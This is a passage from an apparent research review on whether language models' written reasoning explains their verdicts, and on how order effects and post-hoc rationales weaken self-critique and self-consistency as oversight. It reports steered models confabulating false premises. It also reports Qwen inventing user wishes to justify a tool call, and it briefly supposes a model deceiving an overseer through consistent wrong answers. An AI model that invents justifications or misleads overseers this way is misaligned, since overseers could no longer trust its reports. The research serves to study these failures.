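After reversing its answer, one model confabulated support for the new one by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them, as when a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in a random sample of 200 reversals. In 47, false premises supported the new answer, and in 40, the premises were true but didn't support it. Another 108, more than half of the sample, had both a false premise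 and a conclusion that didn't follow, so the model wasn't rationalizing competently in those cases.

When the premises contradict the conclusion, the written reasoning can't explain the answer. The Messi case is less clear, because steering may have produced the false premise, which then produced the answer. Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so steering may have directly caused some of the reversals at that point.

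### Deciding whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which, unlike those five models, were trained to reason at length before answering. For each question, drawn from the benchmarks When2Call or BFCL, the models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before either model wrote its first word of reasoning, a probe could predict its decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks.

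The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning, then recovered. More than 80% of the time, they predicted the same decision before the reasoning as at its end. The reasoning may have changed the decision in some of the remaining cases.

At the strongest setting, steering changed this share of decisions, with 100 examples for each figure:

| Model | Benchmark | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
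|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task changed none.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool was for volume, justified using it anyway, and set the volume to 100.

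Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of Qwen's 62 switches to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of those, Qwen invented facts, settings or wishes that the user never expressed. In the other five, it identified an obstacle and dismissed it. Switches away from a tool call more often involved long hesitation or visible wavering. This may be partly because a model has to supply whatever the request lacks when it is pushed to call a tool, but can decline when it is pushed not to.

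High predictability doesn't prove that the model had already decided. It's often obvious from a request whether any of the tools fits, and a probe may detect that fit instead of a decision. The steering also continued throughout the reasoning and may have worked through it. With reasoning off, the same steering moved Qwen to a tool call on When2Call in only 29% of cases, compared with 62% with reasoning on. So reasoning didn't weaken the effect of the steering and may have strengthened it.

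Reasoning models also differ from one another. When Cox and colleagues steered GPT-OSS 20B, the effect was almost no larger than that of an unrelated push, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. They suggest that such models rely more on what they write.

### Less sign of it in mathematics

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports similar results for three families of models. The models' activations at the end of each option indicated whether they treated that option as correct, and steering those activations made the models confabulate reasoning for the option the experimenters had picked. This happened less often on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

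That makes sense if the models can't do the sums without writing them out. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, written reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 29.1% to 48.0% on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions, but only from 70.5% to 74.2% on common-sense questions. A judge's reasoning is therefore more likely to determine its verdict when its two conflicting answers were calculated. When they were recalled from memory, as with Venice and Vladivostok, the judge may well favour one before it starts to write.

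### Planting "bread"

A model might also be able to consult its earlier activations when asked about its answer. Some of the best evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025, Anthropic). Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

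Lindsey then ran the same conversation again, but added an activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the text before the inserted reply. The model now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for the matching concept reduced how often the model disowned the word. Adding it after the reply, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect, so activating the concept wasn't enough by itself.

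This is evidence that the model had some access to its earlier activations, because its answer depended on them as well as on the transcript. The check may still be very simple. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that measures how well the reply fits the activations that came before it. Altering those activations can fool such a check, even though it does compare the reply with them. The comparison doesn't reveal why the reply was produced, and Claude had no access to why "bread" was there, since its explanation left out the experimenter who had planted it. A judge with this ability might correctly recognise a verdict as its own and still make up the reasons.

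In a related test, Lindsey told models that a "thought" might have been injected and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported none in 100 trials without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layers where each model did best, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

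Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but have to guess what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Injection did little to make Qwen say yes in general, but it did make Qwen agree with some false claims when the question resembled the one about injected thoughts. At one strong setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so this tendency probably explains only part of the result.

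### Recognising their own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognise their own writing. They had five open chat models process their own and one another's replies, and used entropy to measure how uncertain each model was about the next token. Each model was least uncertain when the text was its own. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training showed no such difference. This is recognition in a weak sense, since a model could be more certain about familiar text without representing it as its own.

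The experimenters also asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B to report whether the beginning of its reply had been inserted. In one condition, the model answered a request to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and correctly reported no insertion. They then replaced the internal data stored for the user's request with data from a request to describe haggis. They didn't change the reply, but the model now reported an insertion. The replacement had this effect for all eight topics they tried, though for some, it depended on when they made the replacement.

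The reverse also worked. When the experimenters inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" after the general request, the model gave "inserted" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. When they used the data from the matching specific request, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored data as the model's intention, but the data also represents the user's request. If the model consults data from the haggis request, it is in effect reading a different question, and a reply about another food would look out of place to any reader. The "bread" experiment is better evidence on this point, because it planted a concept that the request didn't mention.

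The model's explicit report used a different mechanism from the one that lowered its uncertainty. Replacing the data changed the report even when the experimenters did it just before the model began to assess its reply. The part of the change that corresponded to surprise and uncertainty had no effect by itself. A judge could therefore respond differently to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it.

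### How to run the test on a verdict

No published experiment seems to have used probing, steering or concept planting on a model's verdict between its own conflicting answers. The closest is probably *Will the Judge Flip?*, which used a judge's internal activity to predict whether its verdict would change with the order. The missing experiment could go like this:

1. Collect yes/no questions that the model answers both ways in separate runs, such as whether Venice is further north than Vladivostok, and record how often it gives each answer.
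2. Put one yes answer and one no answer in a fresh prompt, and have the model reason and choose many times in each order.
3. Use the activations from just before the reasoning to train two probes, one to predict whether the judge will pick the yes answer and one to predict whether it will pick the answer in first place. Test both on new questions.
4. Steer along each probe's direction, but only while the model processes the prompt, and compare the results with equally large pushes in unrelated directions.
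5. Ask raters who don't know about the steering which answer the reasons support and whether they contain invented facts.

With yes/no questions, the probe always has the same two outcomes to predict. Steering only the prompt keeps the steering from acting directly on the final word.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The yes/no probe predicts the verdict, and steering changes both the verdict and the reasons | The judge favoured an answer before it reasoned |
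| The first-place probe does the same | Order influenced the verdict before the judge reasoned |
| Neither probe predicts much, and the verdict becomes predictable during the reasoning | The reasoning, or a random draw within it, determined the verdict |

Random draws also limit how well any probe can do. All runs of one prompt start from the same activations, so the probe makes the same prediction for each of them. If the judge picks the yes answer in a share p of the runs, that prediction can be right at most

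max(p, 1 − p)

of the time, or 60% when p is 0.6. A probe may therefore do badly on close pairs even if the reasoning contributes nothing.

To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the random draw, the experimenter could stop a run after each sentence of reasoning and have the model finish it 50 times from that point. Suppose the share of yes verdicts stays near 60% until the model writes that Venice is above 45 degrees north, then rises to 95%. That sentence would have influenced the verdict, even if a random draw helped produce the sentence. If the share instead stays near 60% until the model states its verdict, the reasoning made little difference and the final draw determined the verdict.

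## What this means for self-critique and self-consistency as oversight

People can't read everything that language models write, so developers often have a model check its own output. Self-critique and self-consistency make this possible without a second model or a known answer. Order effects and unreliable rationales threaten some of these methods more than others, depending largely on whether the model has to read its own conflicting answers and choose between them.

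| Scheme | What settles a conflict between answers | Can presentation order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over final answers | Software counts the answers that match | No |
| Selection among samples | The model reads the candidates and picks one | Yes |
| Critique and revision | The model reads its draft, then keeps or replaces it | Yes, and the draft always comes first |
| Self-generated preference labels | The model's verdicts become training data | Yes, and training can pass the effect on |
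| Consistency check by an outside overseer | The overseer compares answers from separate conversations | Only if a model reads them together |

Voting on multiple-choice questions is a partial exception, because the options have an order. If every sample uses the same order, a model's preference for option A can carry over into the vote. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, describes methods for text models that average predictions over different orders of the options. These methods take extra computation but consistently reduce the position effect.

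### Showing each pair twice

The judge in the earlier example saw 200 pairs in both orders. It picked the same answer both times for 130 pairs and went by order for the other 70. Suppose that one answer in each pair is right, and that the judge picked it in 104 of the 130. If the judge had seen each pair only once, in random order, it would also have got about half of the 70 right by luck. Its accuracy would have been

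(104 + 35) / 200 = 69.5%.

Running both orders takes 400 verdicts instead of 200. The system then accepts only the 130 consistent verdicts, of which 80% are right, and sends the other 70 pairs elsewhere. This identifies which verdicts to ignore, but doesn't improve the judge.

The gain depends on how the system settles those 70 pairs. Tossing a coin would bring overall accuracy back down to 69.5%. A second judge that is right on 60% of them would bring it to 73%, and a person who is right on 95% would bring it to about 85%. None of these methods would correct the 26 pairs on which the judge picked the wrong answer twice.

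A judge that chooses by presentation order on 35% of pairs isn't unusually bad. Older models did so slightly more often in the typical run in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Excluding the items decided by order changed how often a model chose the machine-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42 points in one case.

### Voting on extracted answers

If a model answers Venice 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 samples picks Venice 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples picks it 98% of the time. Voting helps only if the model's most common answer is right. If the model answered Vladivostok 60% of the time, a vote over enough samples would be almost certain to pick the wrong answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) makes the same point about problems where only a minority of samples reach the correct solution.

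*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports separately how voting among sampled answers performs when most samples are right. In those cases, the vote was right more than 99% of the time on both Countdown, a number puzzle, and school mathematics. Over all the Countdown prompts, however, the vote picked a wrong answer 24.7% of the time. A verifier trained for the purpose cut that to 3.1% using the same samples, so the samples usually included the right answer.

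Voting also needs answers that software can match. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had agents vote on their next action on a website. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate action to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. Grouping answers by meaning would avoid this. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tried that on open-ended text, but the method did no better than taking a single sample because the samples varied too little for the choice to matter.

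### Choosing or combining by reading

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, compared several methods that each used four calls to the model. Self-critique spent the calls on feedback and revision. Voting used four samples. The other two methods used three samples and a final call, in which the model either picked one sample or wrote a new answer after reading all three. These are some of the accuracy figures:

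| Model and test | Single answer | Self-critique | Picking one | Voting | Writing a new answer | Any candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 29.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 76.5% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, graduate science | 41.1% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, general knowledge | 80.9% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 86.3% |

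GPT-4o mini would have done better on science and general knowledge if it had given one answer instead of writing three and choosing among them. However, many of the differences are small, and both models are now old.

Newer models can gain a lot from reading their own candidate answers, as they did in the earlier results for mathematics and bug fixes. Singh and colleagues also ran a tournament on programming problems, in which the model compared its solutions two at a time and the software repeatedly paired solutions with similar scores. On hard problems, the tournament raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model, from 40.2% to 63.9%.

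A model that chooses between candidate answers by reading them doesn't always do better with more candidates. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), selection by a model worked fairly well with two candidates but got worse with larger pools, and using a larger judge barely helped. That system used a knockout tournament, in which one bad comparison can eliminate the right answer. If the comparisons also depend on the order of the candidates, the right answer can lose just because of where it was placed.

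A model that reads several candidates and then writes a new answer might be selecting one, combining them, or solving the problem again. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tests which by having Qwen3-4B, a small model, answer competition problems with and without four of its earlier solutions in view.

| Correct solutions among the four | New answer after reading them | Fresh answer without them | Vote among the four |
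|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them made the model less likely to find the right answer. Their wrong answers may not be the cause, because solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The model also wrote only about 1,700 tokens on average after reading four wrong solutions, compared with 8,300 when it started from scratch, so it may have done less work. When two or more solutions were right, voting scored highest, though its lead over reading was too small to be statistically clear. In practice, nobody knows how many of the solutions to a problem are right, so nobody knows which of these results applies to it.

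Some systems repeat the combining step. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that combining even two solutions at each step worked much better than refining one. But when Singh and colleagues tested the method on code, the chance that the pool contained at least one correct solution fell with each round, so the process was discarding or spoiling correct solutions.

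### Revising a draft

In a revision loop the draft always precedes the revision, so a preference for one position doesn't average out. A judge that goes by order will either always keep the draft or always take the revision. Suppose the 200 pairs are drafts and revisions, and the revision is right in 45 of the 70 pairs that order decides. A judge that favours the later answer then gets 149 of the 200 right (74.5%), while one that favours the earlier answer gets 129 (64.5%). The first would seem to be the better critic, even though neither used the content to decide those 70 pairs.

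Many loops don't even ask for a comparison and simply use the revision. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − a)r − a·d,

where a is the accuracy of the drafts, r is the share of wrong drafts that the revision repairs, and d is the share of right drafts that it spoils. If 80% of drafts are right and the model repairs 30% of the wrong ones, it gains two points when it spoils 5% of the right ones and loses two when it spoils 10%. The better the drafts, the less damage a loop can afford.

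In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models tended to get worse when they revised their reasoning without outside feedback. But in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that revision helped on every benchmark when they pooled results from the five models they tested. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which revision changed the answer from wrong to right, then the percentage on which it changed the answer from right to wrong.

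| Model | Logic formulas | BBEH reasoning, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3, or 2.5 for the exam) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

The logic task is to find true/false values that satisfy a formula. These are hard to find but easy to check, and the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one on this task. On the exam, most of the models started with so few right answers that switching to another option at random might have raised their scores. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with voting or with a fresh attempt, so their results show that a second pass can help, but not that critique is the best use of it.

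In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue with the revision in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

Some apparent self-correction is only better formatting. An automatic grader marks an answer wrong if it can't find it in the text, so a revision can gain points by stating the same answer more clearly. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

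total change = change among readable answers + right answers recovered − right answers lost.

An answer is "recovered" if the grader could read it only after the revision, and "lost" if the grader could read it only before. In 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were fairly common, formatting changed accuracy more than content did. Two much larger models gained up to 27.5 points from revision, but had no net gain among answers readable both times. Changing the prompt could make the same revision process look either harmful or helpful. An unreadable first answer may still have been wrong, so some of the recovered points could be real corrections. When Chen and colleagues forced the models to state a readable answer from the reasoning they had already written, a typical gap between the total change in accuracy and the change among readable answers shrank by 71%.

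A wrong draft can also make a model more likely to repeat the mistake in its next attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems for which strong open models had produced both right and wrong solutions. When GPT-OSS-20B was shown one wrong solution, its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, even with an instruction to check the solution first. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems (88.8% to 88.1%), but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from AIME 2025. Telling open models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect.

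When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy declined from round to round, while voting over separate samples steadily improved accuracy. According to *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated self-correction converges as the model's uncertainty falls. But a wrong answer can be stable too, so an overseer shouldn't assume an answer is right because the model has stopped changing it.

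### Training on a model's own verdicts

A developer can also use a model's verdicts as training data. The model picks the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from these picks to score new responses. Other methods reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. *PRISM* (2026) classes these as methods that learn without known answers. If the most common answer is wrong, this training makes the error more common.

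Errors in the labels can be hard to see afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 2B (two billion), on 160,800 pairs of responses after swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on a random share of the pairs. He measured the reward margin, which is the score of the response people preferred minus the score of the other. The average margin halved when he had swapped 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

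Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response scores higher, fell much less:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy hides the damage because it counts only which response scored higher, not by how much. Suppose people prefer response X with probability p. After random swaps of a share s of the labels, the data show a preference for X with probability

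p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p),

and an ideal reward model would learn the margin log[p′/(1 − p′)]. If p is 0.9, the margin is 2.20 with clean labels, 1.21 with 16.3% swapped and 0.66 with 30% swapped. It stays positive until half the labels are swapped, so the ideal model would still put X first and its accuracy wouldn't change at all.

With 30% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed about 20% of the preferences it had learned from clean data, so its ranking changed as well as its margins. A smaller margin isn't harmful by itself, since halving every score leaves the ranking the same. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so roughly 12% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right.

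Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses, and scored their picks with a model trained on the unswapped labels. The picks got worse as the share of swapped labels rose. At 50% they were no better than random, as expected, since swapping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. The models trained on swapped labels still gave their picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but any scorer's top score tends to rise when it has more responses to choose from.

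A judge that goes by order would make most of its errors on close pairs. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This overstates the harm when the order is random, because the judge would still label about half of the close pairs correctly. In the 200-pair example, order produces 35 wrong labels, or 17.5% of the data. If the judge always sees the draft first, the errors will all favor the revision, and the reward model may learn to prefer whatever revisions have in common.

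Training one model both to write and to judge adds another risk. Singh and colleagues did this for code and noted that the model could learn to give every solution a middling score, or to write empty solutions because it could easily mark them as wrong. They prevented this by rewarding only scores close to the correct one and by training the judge only on pairs with at least one working solution. Both remedies need tests that show which solutions work, which a developer who relies on the model's own verdicts does not have.

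### What agreement and reasons are worth

An outside overseer who sees a contradiction like the one about the river and the salt flat can conclude that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right. When the overseer asks again in the same conversation, the model may repeat its first answer only because that answer is in its context, as Gemma did in the experiment on latitudes. Asking in separate conversations avoids that, but a model with a false belief will give the same wrong answer in each one, and a model deliberately deceiving the overseer could do the same.

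Using different models helps, up to a point. Liu calculates how often M models will all agree on the same wrong answer as

floor = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E is the average over problems, and s is the chance that a wrong answer is the popular wrong one. Suppose four models are right 60% of the time and s is 0.5. If every problem is equally hard, they agree on a wrong answer in 0.16% of cases. If they always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, the figure is 2.5%.

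When four models from different developers all agreed in Liu's tests, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems but only 76.9% of the time on graduate science questions. Agreement among repeated samples from one model probably deserves less trust, since their errors had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models from different families.

A rationale can be useful to an overseer even if the judge wrote it to fit a verdict. "Venice is above 45 degrees north and Vladivostok is at about 43" is true, relevant and easy to look up, whatever made the judge pick Venice. Mathematicians likewise judge a proof without asking how its author came to believe the theorem. When Ebadian and colleagues' models chose the sound research design in only one order, their rationales for that choice usually identified the real flaw. An overseer who discarded them because order had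 influenced the verdict would lose good evidence.

This defence works only if someone can check the reasons and they are enough to settle the question. True reasons can still mislead by omission, as does the fact that Vladivostok's winters are colder than Venice's. An overseer could therefore ask for the best case for each answer in separate prompts and check both. For matters of taste, there may be nothing to check. A correct argument about one pair also does little to help an overseer predict how the judge will behave on other pairs, for example whether it will discriminate between job applicants. To predict that, the overseer needs to know what actually drove the verdict.

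### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main evidence | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Twice as many verdicts, plus a way to settle disagreements | Reduces position effects in many tests | Answers the judge gets wrong in both orders |
| Fresh context | Another call, and sometimes repeated work | Better ratings of own code, no pull from a wrong draft | The model's false beliefs |
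| A different judge | A second model or more | Higher accuracy on all seven of Liu's benchmarks | Errors the models share, and the new judge's own order effects |
| Evidence before the verdict | Longer output | Small models, mostly near-identical summaries | Bias in the notes themselves |
| Outside verification | A tool, and a task that it can check | Large gains in logic problems | Whatever the tool doesn't test |

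Showing the model both answers in both orders takes the least work of any remedy that deals directly with order, and it needs no new model. It's worth the extra work whenever a model has to read two answers, unless there is no better way to settle cases where the two orders produce different verdicts.

A fresh context removes the signs that an answer is the model's own, which reduces self-attribution bias. Leaving out the draft also prevents it from influencing the next attempt, but discards any correct steps it contained. Cheng and colleagues tried having the model rewrite or filter the draft first, and also tried training models to start again after rejecting a draft. Both approaches helped, but neither fully restored the accuracy the models had without a draft. Tsui found that training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot for errors in a model's own turn by 76%.

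The best evidence for using other models comes from a design in which they never read the candidate answers. Liu had each model solve the problem itself, then chose the most common answer. This scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, versus 36.7% for a vote among 12 samples from one model. Including stronger models could explain some of the gain, but Liu still found an advantage of 12.5 to 16.7 points after matching for accuracy. When the models differ greatly in ability, a vote may still do worse than the strongest model alone.

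Liu's system can also use fewer calls by querying two models first and all four only when those two disagree. On the mathematics set, this took an average of 2.2 calls per problem and was about as accurate as always querying all four.

Of these remedies, requiring a judge to commit to its evidence before giving a verdict has the weakest support. The earlier protocol greatly reduced the influence of labels, but mostly by producing ties. This approach may be more useful for making a rationale easy to check than for improving the verdict.

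Outside verification has the clearest advantage where it's possible, because the result of a test or proof checker doesn't depend on which answer came first. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into programs for a logic solver and revised them when something failed. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. But feedback doesn't guarantee a repair. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly but struggled with logic errors. A solver also doesn't check whether the model translated the problem correctly, so a program that answers a slightly different question can run without errors and still give the wrong answer.
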